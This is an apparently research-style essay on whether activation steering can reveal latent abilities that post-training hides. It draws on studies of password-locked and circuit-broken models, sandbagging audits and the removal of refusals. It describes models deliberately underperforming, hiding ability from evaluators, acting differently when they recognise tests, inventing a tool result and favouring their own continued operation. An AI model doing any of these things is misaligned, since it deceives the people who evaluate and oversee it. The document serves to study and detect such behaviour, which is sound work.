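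| Olmo 3 7B checkpoint | Steering score | Honesty answers that changed | Control answers that changed | Score with a persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.0 | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0 |
| **Instruct branch** | | | | |
| After instruction tuning | 1.8 | 5.3% | 24.1% | 10.8 |
| After preference training | 0.6 | 3.3% | 9.5% | 0.0 |
| Finished model | 0.3 | 2.5% | 20.6% | 0.0 |
| **Reasoning branch** | | | | |
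| After instruction tuning | 4.2 | 9.6% | 12.3% | 0.0 |
| After preference training | 1.2 | 3.6% | 9.2% | 0.0 |
| Finished model | 6.4 | 14.5% | 22.5% | 0.0 |

Responsiveness to steering fell steadily in the instruct branch. In the reasoning branch, it fell after preference training and then rose above its earlier level. If this pattern is real, tuning can either lower or raise responsiveness, and a model's last stage of training may matter more than the total amount of training.

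However, these effects are very small compared with the 31.2 that the same method scored on Gemma 3 1B. The scores in the table span 6.4 points, and results on Gemma typically varied by 5 to 7 points between random seeds. Clark gives no spread for the Olmo checkpoints. In all six tuned checkpoints, the method also changed a larger share of the control answers than of the honesty answers. Clark suggests that the base model may have scored zero because it couldn't follow the instruction to answer in a set format. These results are a reason to test each stage separately, but they aren't strong evidence for any particular trend.

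### Why tuning might change responsiveness

The simplest explanation for Macocco and colleagues' result is that the prompt outweighs the vector. They observed that the steered instruct models kept following the prompt very well but left the concept out. To raise the probability of the token "carrot" from 1% to 17%, a vector has to add 3 to its score. If tuning has shifted so much probability to other answers to "Tell a secret" that "carrot" starts at 0.01%, the vector has to add about 7.6 to reach 17%. If so, tuned models need a stronger push but aren't otherwise harder to steer.

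Macocco and colleagues didn't test this by varying how much the prompt determines the response. The tool study comes closer, since it includes ambiguous requests that could suit several tools, such as "Help me plan my trip to Paris". If a clear request outweighs the vector, ambiguous ones should be easier to steer. Steering succeeded more often on ambiguous requests than on clear ones in four of the eight main instruct models, and less often in the other four. This weak evidence, from only 15 to 19 trials per model, doesn't support the explanation. However, the models did keep the original tool for a few very specific requests, such as "Calculate 15 * 37".

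Tuning could also connect a direction more closely to the output, which would make models *more* responsive. Wu and colleagues found that, at the last layer, the instruct models' tool vectors point toward the target's name 1.5 to 1.9 times as strongly as the base models' vectors do. When they removed this part of the vector in three instruct models, steering at the last layer switched at most 2 of 210 pairs. At the middle layers where the vectors had the clearest advantage over a push on the names alone, at least 92% of the switches remained.

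The connection to the tool's name accounts for nearly all of steering's effect at the last layer, where the researchers compared base and instruct models, so it is a likely reason for the instruct models' advantage there. Nobody has strengthened the connection in a base model to see whether the advantage disappears, and the connection can't explain steering in the middle layers.

Clark's third proposed mechanism is that safety training adds a component near the output that detects and blocks changes of persona. The results from the persona prompts partly fit this idea. In the instruct branch, prompts telling the model to be honest or dishonest scored 10.8 after instruction tuning and zero after preference training. But they also scored zero throughout the reasoning branch, and Clark did not look for such a component inside the model.

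Training can also reduce this kind of flexibility without blocking, by making a model worse at recognizing the view it is asked to express. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favor one side of a disagreement about values, such as individual freedom against loyalty to the group. With more training, the models became worse at answering from the other side when prompted to. The researchers then asked the models which of two answers expressed the opposing view. On most questions where the prompt had failed, the models could no longer identify the matching answer, and refusal to give it accounted for only a small share of the failures. Further training on identifying the views restored much of what the models had lost and left their default answers mostly unchanged.

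That experiment shows that training toward one kind of answer can weaken a model's response to requests for another, but it used prompts, so it doesn't show how activation steering would have fared. Together with the tool and format results, it suggests that tuning may make models respond more to pushes toward the behaviour it trains and less to other pushes. Developers train models to call tools, obey formats and avoid toxic language, but not to bring up carrots in answer to an unrelated request. No experiment has tested this pattern directly, and the strength of the push could still explain part of it.

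### What responsiveness says about headroom

A model can respond strongly to steering even when it has almost nothing to gain from it. Before steering, the eight main instruct models in the tool study called the right tool for 80–100% of the pairs. Steering then switched 56–78% of pairs to a different tool by full name, and every switch away from a correct call made the call wrong. The models' strong response to steering is therefore not evidence of hidden skill at choosing tools.

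The instruct models in Macocco and colleagues' study hardly responded to steering with concept vectors, but a single sentence in the prompt had the intended effect.

On a test with right and wrong answers, the gain is the number of answers that steering fixes minus the number it breaks, so an evaluator can't judge from the gain alone how strongly a model responded. Suppose two tuned models each gain 2 points on 100 questions. In the first, steering fixed 16 answers and broke 14. In the second, it fixed 2 and changed nothing else. The vector had a large effect on the first model but broke almost as many answers as it fixed, so a better direction might achieve much more. The second model barely responded, and a stronger push might be enough to increase its gain.

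Low responsiveness is a much less convincing explanation for small gains from trained vectors. Training can lengthen a vector as well as change its direction, so its strength isn't fixed at a value chosen for another model. Too weak a vector is therefore unlikely to explain the Qwen2.5-7B instruct model's 3-point gain, though training could still have missed a useful direction. Low responsiveness could more plausibly explain small gains from contrastive vectors, because the experimenter sets their strength. Higher responsiveness could likewise explain larger gains, as on TruthfulQA, where Alpaca and Vicuna may have gained more than LLaMA partly because steering changed their predictions more.

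An evaluator can rule out the worst case by checking that the vector changes a reasonable number of answers before interpreting a small gain. The check needs to use the same vector, because a model that responds to one vector may not respond to another. Gemma 2's base models responded to vectors for format but not for analogies, and a model that readily switches tools might not respond to a vector meant to improve its mathematics.

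## Test models whose hidden ability is known

A small steering gain is hard to interpret because nobody knows how much ability is left to elicit in an ordinary model. Researchers can get around this by training a model to withhold an ability that they know it has. The usual version is a password-locked model, which answers well only when the prompt contains a password. Its score with the password shows what it can do, and its score without the password is the baseline for testing an elicitation method.

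In these models, researchers can calculate steering efficiency directly, with the same kind of ratio as the gap recovered:

e = (steered score − locked score) / (unlocked score − locked score)

The unlocked score is itself only a lower bound on latent ability, so a method can restore slightly more than 100%.

Locked models also show that post-training can increase headroom as well as reduce it. In the gain formula, a lock makes a, the change in the default score, strongly negative but leaves latent ability about the same. Trained vectors raised the Qwen2.5-7B instruct model's mathematics score by only 3 points. *Activation Flow* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) used a locked version of the same model that got none of the paper's 100 school science questions right. Changing the locked model's activations at one layer raised its score to at least 93%. The tasks differ, but the locked model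 clearly had far more headroom on its task, despite more post-training.

### Why researchers first recommended fine-tuning

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced these models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* to find out when fine-tuning brings out a withheld ability. They tested the models on programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining mistakes in code. A few good demonstrations usually restored the ability, and one was often enough for tasks with long answers. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred, probably because the model can learn much less from a single letter than from a full solution.

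Poor demonstrations worked less well, however many the researchers used. Reinforcement learning was also less reliable, because it needs the locked model to produce some good answers by itself. It often restored most of the programming ability but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model rarely answered correctly. Sinii and colleagues' trained vectors also need a model that already produces some good answers.

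*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, steering and fine-tuning on locked models. It found that steering did poorly and recommended fine-tuning wherever possible. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), only fine-tuning worked when the task was to write code.

### Steering methods that come close to fine-tuning

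Le and colleagues then showed that a different activation method could match fine-tuning. They tested it on eleven password-locked Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It restored 94% to 101% of the withheld score, compared with 90% to 103% for fine-tuning. Random directions restored almost nothing, so disturbing the activations wasn't enough by itself.

They think the earlier steering failed partly because the locks respond abruptly. As they made larger changes to one model's activations, accuracy stayed at the locked level and then rose steeply. The instruct version of Gemma 3 4B had similarly switched tools suddenly.

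Their method also worked on several other kinds of test model, though not on all of them:

| Test models | Share of the withheld score restored |
|---|---|
| Eleven password-locked models, multiple choice | 94–101% |
| *The Elicitation Game*'s locked Mistral 7B, base | 94% |
| *The Elicitation Game*'s locked Mistral 7B, instruct | 99% |
| *The Elicitation Game*'s locked Gemma 2 9B | 44% |
| Three models that learned to underperform through reinforcement learning, multiple choice | 95–101% |
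| Three locked programming models, writing code | 92–105% |
| Locked Qwen3-4B, writing code | 39% |

The Mistral pair comes closest here to a matched comparison of base and tuned models. Steering was about equally efficient in both, which supports the premise that instruction tuning leaves efficiency unchanged. But this is only one pair, and both versions had been trained to withhold the same kind of answer.

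*Activation Flow* tested a second method on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B instruct models. Each model was locked in two ways, once by training and once by a prompt asking for wrong answers. With 40 labelled questions, the method raised mean accuracy on new questions from 0.05 to 0.85. Fine-tuning on the same questions reached 0.88, and the unlocked models scored 0.92.

These averages hide large differences between models. The table gives the accuracy for Llama and Mistral in percent:

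| Locked model | Locked | Steered, 4 labels | Steered, 40 labels | Fine-tuned, 40 labels | Unlocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, by prompt | 14 | 83 | 92 | 92 | 93 |
| Llama 3 8B, by training | 2 | 78 | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Mistral 7B, by prompt | 6 | 54 | 69 | 88 | 88 |
| Mistral 7B, by training | 2 | 31 | 72 | 70 | 91 |

Only the models locked by training show that post-training can suppress an ability. The other three models have their ordinary weights, so they show only how much a prompt can lower a score.

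The questions had four options, so guessing would score 25%. A model that scores 5% is avoiding the right answers, and it could gain 20 points just by guessing. If we leave those points out, the method restored 60 of the remaining 67 points, or 90%. The models can't have learned much science from the labels either, since 40 choices among four options contain at most 80 bits of information.

### Models on which the method fails

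Circuit breaking is further training that pushes a model's internal activations away from their original values. After Le and colleagues applied it to a password-locked model, their method no longer worked. The method had restored 99% of the withheld score before circuit breaking, but afterwards it restored −11%, so it made the model slightly worse. Fine-tuning restored at most 19%. With the password, the model still scored within 4 points of its original level, so nearly all of the ability remained.

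*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) reports the same result for a simpler version that acts at a single layer. That version succeeded in 28 of 33 runs on other locks and in none of 15 runs on circuit-broken models. A second method restored the ability in the circuit-broken models, but it reuses activations recorded with a password in the prompt, which is close to supplying the password. The paper also describes the earlier failure of steering as mainly a failure on circuit-broken models, which is a narrower description than Le and colleagues give.

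How researchers score answers can hide such a failure. On *The Elicitation Game*'s circuit-broken model, Le and colleagues' method seemed to restore 89% of the withheld score when they looked only at which answer letter the model ranked highest. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and coherent answers accounted for only 35%.

Fine-tuning isn't always dependable either. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, tested several methods on *The Elicitation Game*'s locked Mistral models. Their own method trains small changes to selected attention heads and leaves the rest of the model frozen. These are plain accuracies in percent, not shares of the withheld score:

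| Method | Password-locked base | Password-locked instruct | Circuit-broken base | Circuit-broken instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Trained changes to attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

On the password-locked models, putting five examples in the prompt worked much better than fine-tuning. Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned on only a few demonstrations, which may explain part of the difference, since Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions. The results also varied widely between runs.

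After fine-tuning, the base version scored higher than the instruct version in all four comparisons. This could mean that withheld ability is harder to restore after instruction tuning, but training may also have locked the two versions to different degrees. The attention-head method shows no such difference on the password-locked pair.

For an evaluator, the most important result is the one on circuit-broken models. They have a great deal of latent ability, and a steering method that works almost perfectly on other locks recovers none of it. So a steering gain of zero is compatible with any amount of latent ability, even when the method has passed demanding tests on other models.

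### Honest reference states and correct answers

Each successful method relied on some information about what good performance looks like. Le and colleagues' method compares runs in which the model performs honestly with runs in which it doesn't. Two to five pairs were enough, and the method needs no correct answers. Researchers can produce honest runs in a test model because they know the password, but an evaluator who suspects that a real model is withholding an ability may have no such runs.

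The honest runs can come from a different task than the one being tested. A direction that Le and colleagues found on one set of questions usually worked on another when the same training had locked both. But directions didn't carry over between different kinds of lock: one taken from a model prompted to underperform restored about 0% of the withheld score in a model trained to underperform. An evaluator therefore can't just ask an ordinary model to answer badly, measure how its activations change, and expect reversing that change to undo another kind of suppression. A version of the method that used no password restored only about 28% of the withheld score.

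*Activation Flow* replaces the honest runs with correct answers. Correct answers are easier to get for an exam with an answer key, but the method doesn't help if the evaluators can't do or check the suspected task themselves. Greenblatt and colleagues raise the same concern about fine-tuning, which may be unreliable when nobody can write good demonstrations.

Directions derived from correct answers sometimes worked better than those derived from honest runs. On the trained Mistral lock, a direction from honest runs left accuracy at 2%, while the direction from 40 labels raised it to 72%. Across the *Activation Flow* tests, the two kinds of direction were almost at right angles, with a median cosine similarity of 0.05.

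The demonstrations also need to come from a task where the model's ability is hidden. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) found that fine-tuning on a single example from such a task was promising, but training on tasks where the model already performed honestly didn't help. Greenblatt and colleagues had similarly found that demonstrations from one locked subject often restored performance on the other locked subjects, while demonstrations from a subject that had never been locked did little.

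### How a lock differs from ability that tuning leaves unused

A password-locked model can already do the whole task well, and its extra training mainly determines when it does so. One change to its activations could therefore plausibly restore the full ability. An ordinary tuned model may fall short for many smaller reasons, such as a careless step or a poor word choice at a critical point. There may be no single change that fixes them all, so an efficiency near 100% on locked models probably overestimates the efficiency on ordinary ones.

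Greenblatt and colleagues list similar reservations. A lock may be a much simpler rule than whatever hides an ability in a real model. They also trained most of their models to do the task especially well when the password was present, which may have made the ability easier to restore. On a small artificial task, they compared models that learned the lock from the start of training with models that learned it afterwards. The models that learned it from the start could still be unlocked, but needed two to four times as much data.

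Ordinary training suppresses some abilities as a side effect, such as the ability to recognise AI-written German in Laubrock's experiments. As with a password lock, the information remains inside the model. But no password brings back the better answers, and the suppression may not follow a clear rule that one direction could reverse. Le and colleagues leave open whether their method would work on unintended suppression.

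Most of the successes also come from multiple-choice questions, where the model produces only one letter. Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make a model underperform on free-form answers, and the suppression was spread over many tokens. In three of four runs, they found no version of their method that both restored the ability and kept the text fluent. Ability that ordinary tuning leaves unused in long mathematical solutions may be spread over many tokens too.

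## What a steering result says about a heavily post-trained frontier model

If steering a frontier model doesn't raise its score on a dangerous-capability test, post-training may have left little to elicit, or the steering vector may have failed to elicit a capability the model has. Experiments on small open models help only a little in deciding between these explanations, because those models differ from frontier models in size and training. Most evaluators can't run the experiment on a frontier model.

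### Scale and access

Most steering experiments that count correct answers used models of 32 billion parameters or fewer. Venhoff and colleagues' hybrids go up to that size, and Macocco and colleagues' comparison goes up to 14 billion. Studies of behaviour have used somewhat larger models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) covers six open-weight models, the largest with 49 billion parameters. The main exception is Vitenko's test of a steering vector on the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, but the vector was meant to shorten solutions, and it slightly lowered accuracy.

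The trends from smaller models conflict, so we can't simply extend them to a frontier model. Macocco and colleagues found that steering toward a concept worked less well as models grew. In Venhoff and colleagues' experiments, steering tended to recover more of the gap in larger distilled models but less of it in larger reinforcement-trained ones.

Steering also requires access to a model's activations, which usually means having the weights. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) lists steering as infeasible for two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private. DeepSeek published R1's weights, but few research groups can run a 671-billion-parameter model with modified activations.

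Outside evaluators often get much less than that. METR, an independent evaluation group, reviewed one section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say they worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and that they expect different terms in future.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general releases. Testing the model this way shows its ability better than testing the public product would, but turning off safeguards doesn't by itself let an evaluator add a steering vector.

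### What developers have published

Three detailed accounts of capability testing describe no attempt to raise a large model's score by steering, so they aren't evidence that steering fails at this scale. They are OpenAI's fine-tuning study of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, the UK Institute's exercise on deliberate underperformance, and the biological testing and model-internals sections of Anthropic's September 2026 system card.

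Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a method fairly close to steering. A tool translates the model's activations into sentences, which an AI investigator compares with what the model wrote, but the tool reads the activations without changing them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, from the UK Institute, reports features in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that seemed related to errors and refusals, and suggests steering with them as future work.

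They did try adding random noise to the weights, hoping to disrupt whatever made a model underperform. The best score across noise levels averaged 1.09 times the normal score when the model was withholding ability and 1.04 times when it wasn't. Picking the best noise level inflates both figures, and the method barely distinguished the two cases.

One announced use of steering would have made a frontier model less useful. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, a commentary on LessWrong, recounts that Anthropic planned to modify queries and steer Fable 5, without telling users, to limit its help with developing frontier models. After a strong negative reaction, Anthropic changed the plan within 48 hours, and users now see when a safeguard switches them to a weaker model. Under the original plan, an outsider measuring the model's skill at AI research might have got a low score caused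 by Anthropic's steering vector.

### Where headroom could remain

Steering should yield little further improvement on tasks that post-training rewarded directly, such as mathematics and coding. In smaller models, steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning improved performance about as much as training all the weights on the same rewards. If a developer has already trained the weights until the gains level off, a vector trained on similar rewards has little to add.

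*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this at a larger scale. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as possible to estimate what a well-funded attacker might achieve. For hacking, they used reinforcement learning on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a program or system and find a hidden string. On harder, professional challenges kept out of training, the model's score rose slightly, but within the margin of error.

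They also fine-tuned the model on successful solutions from a stronger one, and had it propose several next steps and pick the best. None of these additional methods gained more than 4 points. In five simulated networks, every model they tested scored zero without hints. Most of the failures they saw were general ones, such as misjudging time limits, struggling with tools and abandoning a promising approach too early. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively in these general skills.

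But the model could solve many more of the professional challenges with enough attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimate from a fitted curve that it would solve 75% of them at least once in 367 attempts. So the model may still have a good deal of headroom that OpenAI's training couldn't turn into reliable success. A steering vector trained on the same rewards would probably do no better, but that would be because the training was inefficient, and wouldn't prove that the headroom is gone.

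Steering may have more left to elicit on work that is hard to reward automatically. In Anthropic's safety tests, experts who used Mythos 5.1 to plan biological attacks found that it gave overly optimistic plans but readily revised them when challenged. The model evidently had some of the knowledge needed to find the problems but didn't use it by default. A steering vector might have the same effect as a sceptical user. The experts also found that the model rarely produced new ideas and returned to the same design however they prompted it. This could reflect a limit on its ability or a tendency that prompting is too weak to overcome.

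A post-trained model can also leave something it knows out of its answer. In one coding session, an early version of Mythos 5.1 reported the result of a simulation it had no tools to run. The translated activations indicated that it had invented the result. A vector that made the model admit this would improve its honesty but not its code.

### Refusals and versions trained without them

The largest gap between demonstrated and latent ability may be on dangerous tasks, because developers train models to refuse them. If a model refuses a share r of the questions and answers the rest with accuracy q, its score is

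D = (1 − r)q

With q = 30% and r = 90%, the model scores 3%. A vector that stopped all the refusals would raise this to 30% if the model did equally well on the questions it used to refuse. That is a real gain for an attacker, even though the vector would have added nothing to the model's knowledge of biology. The higher score would also be weak evidence about whether the remaining 70% of answers could improve.

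Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss on written questions about creating biological threats. The released version scored zero because it refused. After training that rewarded it for complying and added more biology and web browsing, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. They attribute most of the biology gains to removing refusals and to the browser. Neither could help much on hacking tests, because the original model never refused them and browsing rarely gave it useful information.

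A *helpful-only* version, which the developer has trained without refusals or retrained to drop them, is therefore a better starting point for a steering experiment. Switching off external safeguards is different because it leaves any trained refusals in place. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, have identical weights and differ only in the filters around them. Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only snapshot for the biological tests where refusals had lowered scores, and it gives some outside testers a version with refusal training, a version without it, or both.

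These versions don't perfectly represent the final model. Anthropic's versions still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, though the company doesn't think this affected its conclusions. It also suspects that the over-optimism may be worse in the helpful-only version. An earlier snapshot lacks some of the released model's training.

Removing refusals doesn't necessarily remove hidden underperformance. In the UK Institute's exercise, training models to stop refusing harmful requests cut refusals almost to zero, but the models that were secretly withholding ability did no better on the tests, and most scores got worse. If training penalizes only open refusals, a model could learn to give weak answers instead.

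To check for deliberate underperformance, Anthropic had another model grade 500 transcripts from the helpful-only version's biology tests and 300 from Mythos 5.1's hacking tests. It found no sign of deliberate underperformance that would have affected the results. This evidence is useful but limited, because the UK Institute's testers found nothing suspicious in the transcripts of one deliberately underperforming model. Its creators had trained it to imitate a weaker model's predictions.

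### Comparing steering with fine-tuning

An evaluator with access to the weights can fine-tune the model as well as steer it. Suppose both start from the same helpful-only version with the same prompt and tools. Let f be the fraction of the headroom that fine-tuning elicits and t the number of points it adds by teaching. Then

steering gain = e(L − D)

fine-tuning gain = f(L − D) + t

This assumes that the vector teaches nothing, which is safer for a contrastive vector than for a trained one. There are four possible results:

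| Steering | Fine-tuning | Most likely explanations | Useful next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gain | No gain | Little headroom, or both methods failed | Try both on a copy trained to hide a known ability |
| No gain | Gain | Inefficient steering, or fine-tuning taught the task | Give the original model many attempts |
| Gain | No gain | Headroom that fine-tuning missed, or a lucky steering result | Repeat the steering on new questions |
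| Gain | Gain | Some headroom, perhaps with some teaching | Steer the fine-tuned model |

If neither method helps, it is more likely that the model has little left to elicit, but both methods may have failed for the same reason, as they probably did on the circuit-broken test models. For example, reinforcement learning and trained vectors both need some successful attempts to learn from.

If fine-tuning helps and steering doesn't, the interpretation depends on how much fine-tuning taught the model. Suppose fine-tuning gains 10 points and steering gains none. If fine-tuning taught the model nothing, steering missed at least 10 points of headroom. If all 10 points came from teaching, there may have been no headroom to find. The evaluator can therefore conclude that steering was inefficient only after ruling out teaching.

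If steering improves performance where fine-tuning doesn't, and the gain also appears on new questions, that would show that ability remained in the model. This can happen when fine-tuning damages the model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* warns that training a reasoning model on another model's solutions could disrupt its own reasoning. Among the locked Mistral models, small trained changes to attention heads restored much more ability than ordinary fine-tuning, though that method is more flexible than adding a fixed vector.

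If steering gains 2 points and fine-tuning gains 10 without teaching the model anything new, steering elicited at most a fifth of the headroom. If 8 of those 10 points came from teaching, steering may have elicited everything there was. Steering the fine-tuned model with the same vector helps show whether the two methods overlap. If the vector adds nothing, they probably elicited the same ability, although fine-tuning may also have made the vector less effective.

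OpenAI's hacking result shows only that fine-tuning added little. Without a steering experiment, we can't tell whether gpt-oss belongs in the first row or the third. The biology result is harder to place because the researchers also trained on specialist data and improved the model's use of a browser. Some of the gain may therefore be new ability, and the browser supplies facts that the weights may not contain.

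These results were still good enough to inform a release decision. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded from the tests that the fine-tuned model didn't reach OpenAI's "High" capability level in either area. For biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their data covered only some of the relevant skills and that better tools could have raised the scores, so their result isn't an upper limit.

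### How fine-tuning can teach the test

The UK Institute's exercise shows how hard it is to separate teaching from elicitation. One team prepared five models and password-locked two of them on certain tests. Another team had to find those two, and without using any training it classified only one of the five models correctly after 160 hours of work.

The team then had 80 hours to fine-tune the models. For each test, it trained a model repeatedly on one successful solution by a stronger Claude model. This exposed Cedar, one of the two underperforming models, which then scored higher than it did with its password. The team ran out of time before trying the method on the hacking test where the other model, Oak, was underperforming.

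When the researchers tried it afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 points, but the password had raised it by only 13. The other 22 points could be ordinary headroom that the password didn't release, or something the solution taught. Part of the difference may also be luck, because the team kept whichever training stage scored highest on the test itself.

Tic-tac-toe is a clear case of training teaching a model to do something. After training on one winning game, most models won almost every time. Their opponent always played the same way, so they could win by repeating the moves they had seen. An evaluator who looked only at the score might have concluded that the models had been hiding their skill.

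The same training also improved some honest models. One gained 10 points on GPQA's science questions, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a known honest model used for comparison, gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. Training Llama on a single programming solution produced the same gain on those tasks, so the gain can't have depended on seeing a reasoning answer. The training more likely improved how the model approached or formatted its answers, which counts as headroom even though nobody had hidden it.

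Training on an unrelated task is therefore a useful check on whether fine-tuning has taught the model something new, but it can miss ability that a model withholds in only one area, as it did with Oak. An evaluator could also fine-tune the model on its own correct answers, which adds no outside solutions but works only if the model sometimes answers correctly.

### Steering away from recognizing a test

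Developers do steer frontier models during safety testing, but they do so to study how test awareness affects behaviour. Models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Researchers can find an activation direction that represents this recognition, steer the model against it, and see whether its behaviour changes.

Hua, one of METR's reviewers, describes in a forum post how Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic found that during post-training the model became more aware of being tested. Steering made it mention being tested less often, and sometimes made misaligned responses more common. *Anthropic Published Yudkowsky’s Case*, a critical commentary on Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, which also used interpretability methods, reports that suppressing the model's recognition of tests increased misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation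 with misuse.

These results concern how a model tends to behave. A model that helps with misuse more often after steering already had the ability to help, so the rate of such responses doesn't measure how much steering could raise its score on a test of skill. The results would be relevant to such a test if the model answered questions worse when it recognized that it was being tested, because suppressing that recognition could then raise its score. An evaluator would need to count correct answers to find out whether it does.

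A null result is ambiguous here too. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* measured how often a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model favoured its own continued operation. Steering the model to suppress test recognition left the score almost unchanged. Steering it to increase test recognition lowered the score from 56.7% to 39.9%, and the share of responses with words suggesting awareness of a test rose from 0.8% to 5.2%. Test recognition could evidently affect this behaviour, but the unsteered model may have shown too little of it for suppression to matter.

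Newer models may have more test recognition to suppress. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Mythos 5.2's internal recognition of a test appeared to influence a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post criticizes Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour. For capability tests, the equivalent experiment would be to rerun them with this recognition suppressed and compare the scores.

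### How much reassurance a null result gives

How far a null result should change an evaluator's mind depends on how often the method would have found hidden ability if it existed. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has at least 10 points of headroom. If steering would reveal it half the time, and never shows a gain when it is absent, the chance after a null result is

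(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 11%

A null result from a method that finds such headroom 90% of the time would lower the chance to about 2%. If the method finds it only 10% of the time, a null result would hardly matter, leaving the chance at 18%. Adding fine-tuning helps most if it fails in different cases from steering. If each method works half the time and their failures are independent, two null results lower the chance to about 6%. If they always fail on the same models, the chance stays at 11%, the same as after one null result.

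A null steering result deserves the most weight when the tasks resemble those in post-training, the model is a helpful-only version, and the vector was trained directly for correct answers. The developer has already trained the model to improve on such tasks, so there was probably little left for steering to gain. The result is more convincing if the vector clearly changes the model's answers and fine-tuning yields no gain either. A developer could also train a copy of the model to hide a known ability, then check whether the same steering method restores it. This would test the method at the right scale, but only on an ability that was hidden artificially.

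Nobody has published steering's detection rate for a frontier model, and there are reasons to expect a low one. Contrastive vectors often fail even in small models with plenty of headroom. Long tasks such as hacking a network require many different decisions, but a fixed vector pushes the model the same way at each one. A model that strategically withholds ability might also resist training. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* points out that such a model could avoid ever producing the good attempts that reinforcement learning needs, or perform well only where it detects training.

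An evaluator should raise the estimate of a dangerous capability after a steering gain that holds on new questions, because the gain sets a lower bound on the model's latent ability. A null result sets no upper bound, so one from an unproven method should lower the estimate only slightly. Even a reliable null result applies only to the model with the tools it had during the test, because a steering vector can't give it access to outside information.
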